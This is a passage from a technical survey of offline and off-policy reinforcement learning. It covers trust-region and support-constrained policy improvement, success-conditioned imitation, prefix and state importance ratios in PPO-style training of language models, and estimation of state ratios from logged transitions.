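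On nine robot datasets, Zhuang and colleagues report an average score of 83 for BPPO, 76 for Brandfonbrener and colleagues' method and 62 for the cloned policy. BPPO also beat its one-step version. However, the published algorithm replaces its reference policy with a new one only if the new policy has a higher return, and logged data do not provide that comparison.

### Constraining which actions are possible

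A policy that must stay close to a poor behaviour policy may have little room to improve. Supported Trust Region optimisation (STR) therefore limits which actions the policy may take, but not how often it takes them. The policy must give zero probability to any action that $\mu$ never takes, a condition known as a *support constraint*. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, motivate this by proving that if the KL divergence from $\mu$ is at most $\kappa$ in every state, then

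$$J(\pi)\le J(\mu)+\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{2}},$$

where rewards are non-negative and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. At $\gamma=0.99$ this limit matters only for $\kappa$ below 0.0002, because no gain can exceed $V_{\max}$ anyway. Their experiments make the case better. On a log from a randomly acting half-cheetah robot, two methods anchored to $\mu$ hardly improved on it, while STR did.

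STR updates the policy by

$$\pi_{i+1}(a\mid s)\propto \pi_i(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(A^{\pi_i}(s,a)/\lambda\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the step. The exponential is always positive, so an action has positive probability after the update exactly when it had positive probability before. Starting from $\mu$, the policy can move a long way over many small updates without ever adding an action.

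If the values of every $\pi_i$ are exact, each update improves the policy until it reaches the best one within $\mu$'s support. Each update favours actions with above-average values, so the expected advantage is non-negative in every state and the classical policy improvement theorem applies, whichever states the policy visits. However, the log provides exact values only in a finite problem with unlimited data.

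The support constraint by itself gives little protection. In the two-state example, $\mu$ takes all four actions, so the harmful candidate $\pi$ satisfies the constraint. If the critic's estimate for action $d$ stays at the mistaken value of 2.2, STR's updates converge to a policy that chooses $b$ and then $d$, which earns nothing.

A second theorem by Mao, Zhang and colleagues covers estimated values. It assumes that the critic's function class can approximately represent every value the fitting procedure requires, and that no $\pi_i$ visits a state-action pair more than $C$ times as often as the pair appears in the log. It then bounds the loss at each step with high probability. The part of the bound due to the change in state distribution shrinks with the square of the step size, but the part due to critic error shrinks only in proportion to the step size. Small steps therefore don't prevent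 errors from accumulating over many updates.

STR averaged 77.5 on 15 robot datasets, compared with 69.4 for the one-step method. The difference was much larger on six maze datasets, where the policy must join pieces of different logged paths to reach a goal. STR averaged 71.7 on these, while the one-step method averaged 18.8 and scored near zero in the medium and large mazes. Repeated evaluation should help most in this setting, because the value of reaching a junction depends on what an improved policy would do next.

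### Dividing one step into several

In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) ask whether several small steps work better than one large one. They start from TD3+BC, a simple offline method that trains a policy to choose actions the critic values highly and penalizes the squared distance from the logged action. The weight on the critic's value acts as a step budget. Their method divides the budget equally among up to four policies. The first stays near the logged actions, each later policy stays near the one before it, and only the last is deployed.

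Re-centring the penalty this way can reach policies that no single step can. Choi and colleagues give an example with two coordinates that both start at 1, where a single step of size $h$ takes them to $1/(1+h)$ and $1/(1+2h)$. Two steps of size 1 take them to $1/4$ and $1/9$. A single step needs $h=3$ to bring the first coordinate to $1/4$, and it leaves the second at $1/7$ rather than $1/9$.

The table gives their average scores on nine D4RL robot tasks.

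| Number of policies | Budget up to 1.5 | Budget above 1.5, up to 10 | Budget above 10, up to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (TD3+BC) | 66.6 | 41.9 | 19.3 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 63.8 | 24.9 |
| 3 | 68.7 | 71.2 | 33.2 |
| 4 | 69.1 | 79.9 | 41.4 |

The 38-point gap at intermediate budgets overstates the advantage users would see. Choi and colleagues drew the boundaries between budget ranges after seeing the results, and the intermediate range begins just above the budget at which TD3+BC does best. In a fairer comparison, they chose each method's budget on two of the three robots and tested it on the third. Four policies then averaged 78.4 and TD3+BC averaged 74.8, with four policies scoring 17.1 points higher on one robot and 8.9 lower on another. The main benefit of four policies seems to be that a badly chosen budget does less damage.

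This benefit may not come from re-centring. In a control experiment, Choi and colleagues anchored the second, third and fourth policies to the first instead of to their predecessors. The re-centred version scored 0.73 points lower on average, with an interval from −10.6 to 8.1, and the difference on single tasks ranged from −32.8 to +24.9. The benefit could also come from a more accurate critic, because the critic learns the value of following the first of the four policies rather than the final one. The first policy has only a quarter of the budget, so it stays closer to the logged actions. The measurements confirm that it is closer, but they don't show that the critic is more accurate.

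The paper's improvement theorem concerns the average value that a fixed critic $\hat Q$ gives to the policy's actions in the logged states:

$$\hat F(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\mu,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\hat Q(s,a)\big].$$

This average rises along the chain of policies if the optimisation errors are small, but it is not the return $J$. If the critic is exactly $Q^\mu$, $\hat F$ rises by $(1-\gamma)L_\mu(\pi)$ from $\mu$ to $\pi$. The theorem then guarantees a higher surrogate, but the harmful candidate in the two-state example also has a higher surrogate. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) gives a comparable result for methods that learn a model of the environment. A small enough KL step improves the policy under a fixed distribution over models, so the improvement carries over to the real environment only to the extent that those models are accurate.

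All these methods still need someone to choose how far the policy may move. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the balance between value and imitation during training. Using one configuration for 39 datasets, they report scores 35% higher on average than their baseline's. Their theorem rules out a drop in performance when the predicted gain exceeds a penalty for changing the policy, but the algorithm encourages that condition without enforcing it.

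*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) uses several critics to estimate how much better the policy's action is than the logged one, and sets the balance from how much their estimates differ. It applies this to ReBRAC, a relative of TD3+BC whose critic evaluates the learned policy while its penalty uses the logged actions. The predicted improvement, averaged over the log, therefore estimates the mirrored form of the performance-difference lemma, up to the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$.

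### Imitating only what succeeded

A common way to improve a policy is to keep the logged trajectories that succeeded and train a new policy to imitate them. This requires neither a critic nor an explicit trust region. Developers of language models do this when they fine-tune a model on its own correct answers. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that this procedure exactly solves a trust-region problem.

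Let the return be 1 for success and 0 for failure, without discounting, so that $V^\mu(s)$ is the probability of success from state $s$. By Bayes' rule, the actions on successful trajectories follow the policy

$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=\mu(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q^\mu(s,a)}{V^\mu(s)}=\mu(a\mid s)\Big(1+\frac{A^\mu(s,a)}{V^\mu(s)}\Big).$$

An action that doubles the chance of success becomes twice as likely. Averaging the advantage over these new probabilities gives

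$$\frac{A^\mu(s,\pi_+)}{V^\mu(s)}=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\bigg[\Big(\frac{A^\mu(s,a)}{V^\mu(s)}\Big)^2\bigg]=\chi^2\big(\pi_+(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\mu(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ on the right is the average of $(\rho-1)^2$ under $\mu$, where $\rho$ is the action ratio. The middle expression, which Russo calls *action-influence*, measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success. $\pi_+$ has the highest surrogate of all policies whose chi-squared divergence from $\mu$, summed over the states on successful trajectories, is at most the total action-influence in those states. This total is the radius of the trust region, and it is determined by the data.

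Russo writes the true improvement as the surrogate plus a remainder:

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=L_\mu(\pi)+\sum_s\big(\tilde d^\pi(s)-\tilde d^\mu(s)\big)A^\mu(s,\pi),$$

where $\tilde d$ is the expected number of visits to a state. The remainder is the surrogate's error, which the trust-region bounds limit by keeping the two policies close. For $\pi_+$ no such limit is necessary. The expected advantage is an average of squares multiplied by $V^\mu(s)$, so it is never negative in any state. The remainder can still be negative, if $\pi_+$ makes fewer visits to the states where it gains most, but by the policy improvement theorem it can never outweigh the surrogate.

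The result extends to returns between 0 and 1 if each trajectory counts as a success with probability equal to its return. In the two-state example, this means weighting each episode by its discounted return. The resulting policy chooses $b$ about 15% of the time and always chooses $c$. Its surrogate is 0.051 and its true gain is 0.060, so the remainder is positive here. The gain is safe but small compared with the best policy's gain of 0.738.

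The method is typically this conservative. Russo gives an example with two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. If $\mu$ picks each option half the time, $\pi_+$ picks the better one 50.5% of the time, which closes only 1% of the gap between $\mu$ and the best policy.

Practitioners often define success as a return above some threshold, so the guarantee applies to the chance of exceeding that threshold rather than to the average return. In a simulated choice among 100 options, Russo found that moderately high thresholds improved the average return more than a definition faithful to the average return did. Very high thresholds reduced the average return because they favoured options whose returns were volatile but low on average.

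The guarantee also concerns the exact $\pi_+$, whereas a finite log gives only a fitted version $\hat\pi$. If the fitted policy's imitation loss exceeds the minimum by $\Delta$, Russo bounds the difference in success probability by

$$|J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_+)|\le\sqrt{M\Delta/2}.$$

In the proof, $M$ is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often $\pi_+$ visits a state to how often the successful logged trajectories visit it. $M$ equals 1 if the environment is deterministic, such as when a language model adds tokens to a text. In a random environment, some logged trajectories succeeded through luck that imitation can't reproduce. The new policy may then often reach states that are rare among the logged successes, and a small average fitting error no longer ensures a small loss.

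## Reweighting logged states instead of sampling new ones

The surrogate goes wrong because it counts each state as often as $\mu$ visits it. Importance sampling can correct those counts in the same way that it corrects actions. If every logged state gets the *state ratio* $w(s) = d^\pi(s)/d^\mu(s)$ as its weight, the performance-difference lemma becomes an average over logged states:

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\mu,\,a\sim\pi}\big[w(s)\,A^\mu(s,a)\big].$$

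Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2021) start from this identity in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Soft Behavior Regularization*. It has no penalty term, and the critic only has to evaluate $\mu$. The identity holds however far $\pi$ is from $\mu$, as long as $\mu$ sometimes visits every state that $\pi$ visits. If $\mu$ never reaches one of those states, no weight can make up for the missing data.

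In the two-state example, $w(s_0) = 1$ and $w(s_1) = 0.081/0.009 = 9$. The surrogate gave $s_1$ a weight of 0.09, and multiplying that by 9 restores the true change:

$$0.496 - 0.09\times 9\times 1.40 = -0.638.$$

Although the formula is exact, an estimate from a finite log has sampling error. Suppose we know all the advantages and both ratios and have 1,000 episodes from $\mu$. About 100 of them reach $s_1$, and each of these counts nine times. If we average the advantages over $\pi$'s action choices, the estimate has a standard error of 0.11. If we instead use the logged actions, weighted by their action ratios, the standard error rises to 0.36, because the ten or so episodes with action $d$ now count 72 times each.

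### Action ratio, prefix ratio and state ratio

The action ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for what a policy does in a state, but not for how likely the policy is to be there. That depends on the earlier decisions, whose ratios multiply to give the *prefix ratio*:

$$\rho_{<t}=\prod_{i<t}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid s_i)}.$$

This is the probability of the whole history up to time $t$ under $\pi$, divided by its probability under $\mu$. The environment's transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel.

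Several histories can lead to the same state. The probability that $\pi$ is in $s$ at time $t$ is the sum of its probabilities for all of them, and each equals $\mu$'s probability multiplied by the prefix ratio. Dividing the sum by $\mu$'s own probability of being in $s$ gives

$$w_t(s)=\frac{\Pr_\pi(s_t=s)}{\Pr_\mu(s_t=s)}=\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\rho_{<t}\mid s_t=s\big].$$

The state ratio at a fixed time is therefore the average prefix ratio over the histories by which $\mu$ arrives. Averaging removes variance, as the law of total variance makes explicit:

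$$\mathrm{Var}(\rho_{<t})=\mathrm{Var}\big(w_t(s_t)\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\rho_{<t}\mid s_t)\big].$$

The last term is never negative, so the state ratio never has the larger variance. The term is zero when each state has only one history, and the two ratios are then equal. This holds for $s_1$, which $\mu$ and $\pi$ can reach only by choosing $b$ first, and the action ratio of $b$ is $0.9/0.1 = 9$.

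After two steps every episode has reached the end state under either policy, so the state ratio there is 1. But the prefix ratio still depends on the path. It is 0.11 for episodes that began with $a$, 2 for those that went through $b$ and $c$, and 72 for those that went through $b$ and $d$. These paths have probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 under $\mu$, so the prefix ratio has mean 1 and variance 51. If another decision followed, weighting it by the prefix ratio would add this variance for no benefit.

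The discounted ratio $w(s)$ pools visits at different times, so it is also an average of the $w_t(s)$, weighted by how much $\mu$'s visits at each time contribute to $d^\mu(s)$. In text generation, a prefix can occur at only one position $t$, so $w(s) = w_t(s)$ for that $t$.

Reducing the variance of the weighted reward at every step does not guarantee a smaller variance for the sum. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, estimated returns using one ratio for the whole trajectory, the prefix ratio for each reward, or the ratio for each state and action. In one of their two-step examples, the variances were 0.230, 0.269 and 0.320 respectively, the reverse of the expected order. This can happen because the weighted rewards at different steps are correlated, and averaging the ratios can remove a negative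 correlation that had been cancelling some of the noise. Over long horizons the expected order tends to return. Liu and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the variance with whole-trajectory ratios grows exponentially with the horizon, while the variance with state-action ratios in some cases grows only quadratically.

### How quickly the weights spread

In $s_0$ the action ratio is $1/9$ for $a$ and 9 for $b$. Its average under $\mu$ is 1, but the average of its square is

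$$0.9\times\tfrac{1}{81}+0.1\times 81 = 8.11.$$

Over five independent decisions of this kind, the squared prefix ratio averages $8.11^5$, or about 35,000. Most paths then have weights near zero, and a few have very large ones.

The *effective sample size* expresses this as a loss of data. For $N$ samples with weights $W$, it is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,\frac{(\mathbb{E}_\mu[W])^2}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[W^2]},$$

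roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would carry the same information. After one decision like the one in $s_0$, 1,000 logged episodes are worth about 123. After five such decisions, a million episodes are worth about 28.

Small differences between policies have the same effect over a longer path. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, give the general formula for independent ratios:

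$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{t}\rho_i\Big)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1+\chi_i^2)-1,$$

where $\chi_i^2$ is the average chi-squared divergence between the two policies at step $i$. With a divergence of only 0.001 per token, the effective sample size after 4,096 tokens is 1.7% of the actual one.

State ratios can avoid this growth if the influence of early states fades over time. In the two-state process used earlier for long-run averages, the long-run state ratios are 0.95 and 1.05, while the squared prefix ratio averages about 100 after 100,000 steps. But a logged path gives only its own prefix ratio, so when different histories can lead to the same state, we have to estimate the state ratio from many transitions.

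### The ratio that PPO leaves out

PPO weights each logged action by its action ratio and in effect sets the state ratio to 1. Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, points out that the training program already has the log-probabilities needed to restore the missing ratio. The program stores the old policy's log-probability for each action and computes the new policy's anyway. Summing the differences along the path gives the logarithm of the prefix ratio. This takes one line of code and no extra run of the network.

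This correction is right on average in any MDP, and right on every path if the process is *history-injective*, meaning that only one history leads to each state. Text generation has this property because the state is the text so far. The property still holds with random events if the state records them, as when a tool's output becomes part of a language model's context. Scheduling usually lacks the property, because assigning job A and then job B can produce the same partial schedule as the reverse order. Having the policy fill the slots in a fixed order restores it.

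Because the full ratio varies so much, Siboni raises it to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives PPO, and $\alpha=1$ gives the exact correction. To compare values of $\alpha$, he used sequences of six tokens from a vocabulary of four. There are only 4,096 such sequences, so he could compute every quantity exactly. The reward depended only on the last token, and he made the new policies by randomly changing the old policy's scores. The table gives the results for the largest drift, an average KL divergence of 0.33.

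| Correction | Mean squared error | Cosine with the true gradient | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, $\alpha=0$ | 0.296 | 0.20 | 100% |
| $\alpha=0.10$ | 0.229 | 0.33 | 98% |
| $\alpha=0.25$ | 0.203 | 0.53 | 90% |
| $\alpha=0.50$ | 0.296 | 0.81 | 70% |
| Full, $\alpha=1$ | 2.90 | 1.00 | 26% |

The errors are for improvement estimates based on a single sequence, and nearly all of each error is variance. Even PPO's bias was below 0.0003. The partial correction therefore did better than PPO here by reducing variance. Its prefix weight partly cancelled extreme action ratios at rarely visited prefixes. PPO's gradient error was more serious. A cosine of 0.20 means that its expected update was almost perpendicular to the direction that raises the return fastest, and more data would not change that. The full correction had the right direction, but it would need about ten times as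 many sequences as PPO to estimate the improvement equally well.

The correction changes the gradient in two ways. Write $z_t = \nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ for the direction that makes the action at step $t$ more likely, and $\hat A_t$ for its estimated advantage. Without clipping, the correction adds the following to PPO's gradient at step $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\rho_t\hat A_t\Big(\big(\rho_{<t}^{\alpha}-1\big)z_t+\alpha\,\rho_{<t}^{\alpha}\sum_{i<t}z_i\Big)\Big].$$

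The first term, the *reweighting* channel, scales PPO's own update up where the new policy has made the prefix more likely and down where it has made it less likely. The second, the *credit-routing* channel, passes the advantage at step $t$ back to the earlier actions that led to it.

Credit routing corrects the surrogate's error in the two-state example. At the candidate $\pi$, the surrogate's gradient predicts a gain of $0.62\varepsilon$ from raising the probability of $b$ by a small $\varepsilon$. But $b$ leads to $s_1$, where $\pi$ has an expected advantage of $-1.40$. With $\alpha=1$, credit routing subtracts $0.9\times1.40\,\varepsilon = 1.26\varepsilon$, which gives the true effect, $-0.64\varepsilon$.

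Both channels are zero at $\pi=\mu$ if the advantages are exact, which agrees with the earlier result that the surrogate has the correct gradient there. They matter once the policy has moved away from the data, or if the estimated advantages do not average to zero in each state. Siboni also argues that the correction can help systematically only if late actions still affect the reward and their value depends on what came before. Even then, it may only speed up learning, and it changes the final result mainly when an early mistake could make rewarded samples so rare that the policy never recovers.

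### Where the correction helped in training

Siboni tested these conditions with a task in which the first token determined which last token would earn a reward. A small transformer, trained from ten random seeds, learned the task every time with $\alpha=0.1$, seven times with PPO and six times with the full correction. The failed runs had settled early on a first token that could never lead to a reward. With a different optimiser and a high learning rate, the successes fell to five with $\alpha=0.1$, three with PPO and none with the full correction.

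With a pretrained language model of 0.5 billion parameters, $\alpha=0.1$ raised the average return early in training by 6.7 percentage points over PPO, improving it in all 16 paired runs. Every PPO run still learned the task, even when Siboni started the model with a strong preference for the wrong first choice. In a control task where the first choice did not affect the reward, the gain was 1.9 points and only half the runs improved. The full correction made all ten of its control runs worse, which is expected when a method adds variance and there is little bias to remove.

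On scheduling problems with published training settings, the policy hardly changed while training reused a batch, and the correction beat PPO in only 4 of 60 comparisons. The correction helped when Siboni used each batch 30 times during the first 50 iterations and then returned to ordinary PPO. On a hard problem with 20 jobs and seven machines, it raised the area under the learning curve by 0.018 to 0.087 compared with the same reuse schedule without it. The gain was largest at the tightest deadline.

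On another scheduling problem, the correction beat uncorrected reuse by 0.364, mostly because the uncorrected runs collapsed. It beat plain PPO by 0.100, but there were only six runs and the difference was not statistically significant. On an easier task at the normal rate of reuse, applying a correction for only the first 50 iterations gained 0.028 over PPO, while applying it throughout lost 0.023.

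Switching off the correction works in these experiments because new batches keep arriving. On a fixed log, the bias the correction removes and the variance it adds would both keep growing.

### Keeping the product under control

Language models need some way to limit the prefix ratio because their responses run to thousands of tokens. Cumulative Token Policy Optimization (CTPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, keeps the full product up to and including the current token but clips it. They found that the spread of its logarithm grew with $\sqrt t$ during training. A fixed clipping range therefore affected almost no early tokens but up to 20% of late ones. CTPO instead allows the range

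$$e^{-0.025\sqrt t}\;\le\;\prod_{i\le t}\rho_i\;\le\; e^{0.05\sqrt t},$$

which runs from 0.975 to 1.05 at the first token and from about 0.11 to 87 at token 8,000. It clips 5% to 10% of tokens at every position.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, before clipping, this weight gives an unbiased gradient if the advantages are exact. In practice, CTPO gives every token in a response the same score, based on the reward for the complete response. That reward also depends on the later tokens, which were sampled from $\mu$ and which the weight does not correct for. The weighted reward at token $t$ therefore estimates the return from sampling the first $t$ tokens from $\pi$ and the rest from $\mu$, the same kind of hybrid policy as in the recursive proof of the performance-difference lemma.

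CTPO was tested on competition mathematics, using models that could run Python code. The main comparison was with GSPO, which weights a whole response by the geometric mean of its action ratios. With a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 43.2% for GRPO, 47.7% for GSPO and 51.4% for CTPO. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 54.6%, 55.5% and 58.8%. With a fixed clipping range, CTPO's accuracy on the larger model fell to 55.7%, so nearly all of its lead over GSPO on that model depended on the changing range.

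In *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) take the $t$-th root of the product instead, which gives the geometric mean of the ratios so far. If the log-ratios are independent and normal with variance $\sigma^2$, the product has a variance of $e^{t\sigma^2}-1$, while the variance of its root shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. However, long prefixes all get nearly the same weight, so the correction fades where the mismatch is greatest. Their clipping range narrows with $1/\sqrt t$, which is the same scaling as CTPO's rule. Taking the root divides the logarithm by $t$, so a limit proportional to $\sqrt t$ on the log of the product is the same as a limit proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ on the log of its root. Cai and colleagues report gains over GRPO of up to 48% in mathematics and 12% in coding.

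Minimum Prefix Ratio (MinPRO) avoids the product altogether. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, multiply the current action ratio by the smallest earlier one:

$$\rho_t\,\min_{i<t}\rho_i.$$

If the new policy has made any earlier token very unlikely, every later token gets little weight. The minimum never rises as the response gets longer, and in a long response it will usually be below 1. MinPRO therefore reduces the weight of prefixes that have become unlikely but barely raises the weight of those that have become more likely.

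Lei and colleagues delayed each batch of responses before using it for training. The table shows an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, by the number of updates between the policy that generated the responses and the policy being trained. CISPO uses the same clipping limits as MinPRO but only the current action ratio. M2PO is a clipping method designed for old data.

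| Method | 0–15 updates | 32–47 updates | 64–79 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.8 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| GSPO | 59.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| CISPO | 58.7 | 56.8 | 56.6 |
| M2PO | 58.5 | 58.7 | 56.9 |
| MinPRO | 59.3 | 59.4 | 58.3 |

The methods hardly differ when the data is fresh. With older data, GRPO loses more than ten points and MinPRO loses at most one, although MinPRO's lead over the best rival is small. As in the CPPO comparison, these scores are from each method's best checkpoint.

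At the longest delay in the table, Lei and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the ratios. The geometric mean scored 57.3 and the full product scored 52.7. The full product is the only one of these weights that is exact in theory, but it did worse than CISPO, which has no prefix correction. The product had fixed clipping limits in this test, which had also hurt CTPO.

Another option is to remove part of the ratio by drawing new samples. *REVO* (2026) does this for distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher. The current student draws a new next token at each stored prefix, so that token needs no correction. Replacing the prefixes too would require the student to write the whole response again, so *REVO* keeps them and corrects for them with a capped approximation of the ratio.

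### Learning after an unlikely prefix

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) investigated what goes wrong when training ignores the prefix ratio for 1,024 updates on each set of responses, where four is typical. With GRPO's usual clipping range, training was stable but accuracy levelled off early. When they allowed ratios from 0 to 5, the model learned quickly and then collapsed.

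They traced the collapse to responses that scored below average, whose tokens GRPO makes less likely. After many updates, some of those tokens had action ratios below 0.0001. Removing only these tokens from training did not prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens that came after them in the same responses did, even though the action ratios of those later tokens were not especially small.

The prefix ratio explains this result. A single token ratio of 0.0001 multiplies the prefix ratio of every later token, so an exact correction would shrink those tokens' updates by a factor of 10,000 unless other tokens' ratios offset it. GRPO uses only each token's own ratio, so it keeps updating at full strength on text that the current policy would almost never generate.

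Tian and colleagues also prove that the mismatch can be arbitrarily large even when the later tokens' own ratios are ordinary. If these tokens make up a share $m$ of the logged tokens, and $\pi$ reaches their prefixes at most $r$ times as often as $\mu$ did, the chi-squared divergence of the logged prefixes from $\pi$'s is at least $m(1-r)^2/r$. For $m=0.01$ and $r=0.0001$, this is about 100. The theorem covers only the size of the mismatch, so the evidence that the mismatch causes the collapse comes from their experiments that removed tokens.

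Mu-GRPO keeps the wide clipping range and discards any below-average response that contains a token with a ratio under 0.0001. This removed an average of 0.2% to 4% of tokens, depending on the model. The table shows total training time and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, again at each run's best checkpoint.

| Model | GRPO, 4 updates per set | GRPO, 1,024 updates | Mu-GRPO, 1,024 updates |
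|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 (23.7 h) | 41.8 (17.9 h) | 48.0 (18.1 h) |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3 (58.2 h) | 41.2 (23.6 h) | 48.2 (25.9 h) |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 (61.9 h) | 60.2 (54.5 h) | 68.6 (51.3 h) |

Mu-GRPO matched or outperformed standard GRPO on four of the five models tested (the exception was Qwen3-Base-8B), and training took about a third less time on average.

In one further test, which was close to learning from a fixed log, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for all 4,096 updates only on responses from the original model. Accuracy reached 45.7%, compared with 48.0% when they generated new responses three times during training.

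## Estimating the state ratio from logged transitions

We cannot estimate $w(s) = d^\pi(s)/d^\mu(s)$ by counting visits, because the log contains only $\mu$'s visits. But both policies act in the same environment, so a logged transition is evidence about where an action leads, whichever policy chose it. $\pi$'s visits depend only on where episodes start, how $\pi$ acts and where its actions lead.

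### Starts and arrivals

A policy is in a state $s'$ either because an episode has just started there or because an action has just led there. In the discounted visitation distribution, starts have a total weight of $1-\gamma$ and arrivals have the rest:

$$d^\pi(s') = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

This is the *flow equation*, which appeared in compact form in the limit on how far the visited states can move.

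To get an equation for the ratio, write $d^\pi(s) = w(s)\,d^\mu(s)$ and $\pi(a\mid s) = \rho(s,a)\,\mu(a\mid s)$, where $\rho$ is the action ratio, and divide by $d^\mu(s')$:

$$w(s') = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s')}{d^\mu(s')} + \sum_{s,a}\frac{\gamma\,d^\mu(s)\,\mu(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)}{d^\mu(s')}\;w(s)\,\rho(s,a).$$

The fractions are the shares of $\mu$'s visits to $s'$ that were starts or that came from each earlier state $s$ and action $a$. They add up to 1 because the behaviour policy also obeys the flow equation. The ratio at $s'$ is therefore an average over these visits, in which a start counts as 1 and an arrival from $(s,a)$ counts as $w(s)\,\rho(s,a)$.

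In the two-state example, every visit to $s_0$ is a start and every visit to $s_1$ comes from $s_0$ through $b$. The equation therefore gives the same ratios as before, $w(s_0) = 1$ and $w(s_1) = 1\times 0.9/0.1 = 9$. The end state leads back to itself, so its ratio appears on both sides of its equation, and solving for it gives 0.92.

With few states, we can estimate the fractions by counting, then solve the linear equations directly or by repeated substitution. For the state-action version, *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) proves that substituting any guess into the right-hand side multiplies its KL divergence from the true answer by at most $\gamma$. With many states, hardly any state occurs twice in the log, and the estimators differ mainly in how they handle this.

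Methods also differ in which state distribution they use as the ratio's denominator. Logged states follow $d^\mu$ only if each transition at step $t$ is weighted by $\gamma^t$, but many methods weight all transitions equally. In 1,000 episodes of the example, $\mu$ makes about 1,000 decisions in $s_0$ and 100 in $s_1$. With equal weights, the ratios are 0.11 and 0.891 instead of 1 and 9. Either pair of ratios gives the true change of $-0.638$ when applied to averages that use the same weighting of the log, but combining ratios from one weighting with averages from the other gives a wrong answer.

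### Temporal differences in reverse

Temporal-difference learning normally moves the value of a state towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Estimating the ratio reverses this direction, so after a logged transition from $s$ to $s'$, the learner moves $w(s')$ towards $w(s)\,\rho(s,a)$. After a start, it moves $w$ towards 1. According to *AVG-DICE* (Che, Chan and colleagues, 2025), COP-TD, which Hallak and Mannor introduced in 2017 and Gelada and Bellemare took up in 2019, works this way.

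The equation for $w(s')$ holds only on average over the transitions by which $\mu$ reaches $s'$. If we square the error of each transition and minimise the total, we also penalise the spread among arrivals, which biases the result towards weights that vary too little. An unbiased estimate of the squared *average* error needs two independent arrivals in the same state. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) points out that a log seldom contains two such arrivals. Ordinary temporal-difference learning has the same problem with next states, but it is harder to solve here because an ordinary simulator can draw a second next state but not a second previous state.

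Treating the target as fixed during each update avoids this bias, but the updates may not converge with function approximation. Che and colleagues note that COP-TD has no convergence guarantee.

### Testing the flow equation with functions

Liu and colleagues avoid the square. They multiply the error in the equation by a *test function* $f(s')$ and average over the log:

$$L(w,f) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim d^\mu}\big[\big(w(s)\rho(s,a)-w(s')\big)f(s')\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_0}\big[(1-w(s))f(s)\big].$$

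Each transition now enters linearly, so one arrival per state is enough for an unbiased estimate. If $\mu$ visits every state, $w$ is the true ratio exactly when $L(w,f)=0$ for every $f$. The estimator chooses the ratio whose worst violation is smallest:

$$\min_w\,\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\,L(w,f)^2.$$

Suppose we set $w=1$ everywhere in the example, as the surrogate does, and choose the test function that is 1 in $s_1$ and 0 elsewhere. Only arrivals in $s_1$ count, and

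$$L = 0.9\times0.1\times0.1\times(9-1) = 0.072.$$

This is exactly the missing weight, $d^\pi(s_1)-d^\mu(s_1) = 0.081-0.009$.

The inner maximum needs no search if $\mathcal F$ comes from a *kernel* $k$, a function that measures how similar two states are. Without discounting, and with $\Delta = w(s)\rho(s,a)-w(s')$ for one transition and $\bar\Delta$ for another, independent one, the maximum is

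$$\max_{f\in\mathcal F}L(w,f)^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\,\bar\Delta\;k(s',\bar s')\big].$$

Pairs of transitions that arrive in *similar* states replace repeated arrivals in the same state. The remaining problem is an ordinary minimisation over $w$, which can be a neural network.

The test class $\mathcal F$ determines which errors the method can detect. Liu and colleagues prove that if we reweight logged rewards with $w$, the error in the estimated return equals $L(w,V^\pi)$, up to the factor $1-\gamma$. A class that contains $V^\pi$ is therefore rich enough for estimating returns. To control the error of $w$ in every state, the class needs a function for each state $s$ that gives the discounted number of visits $\pi$ will make to $s$ from any starting state.

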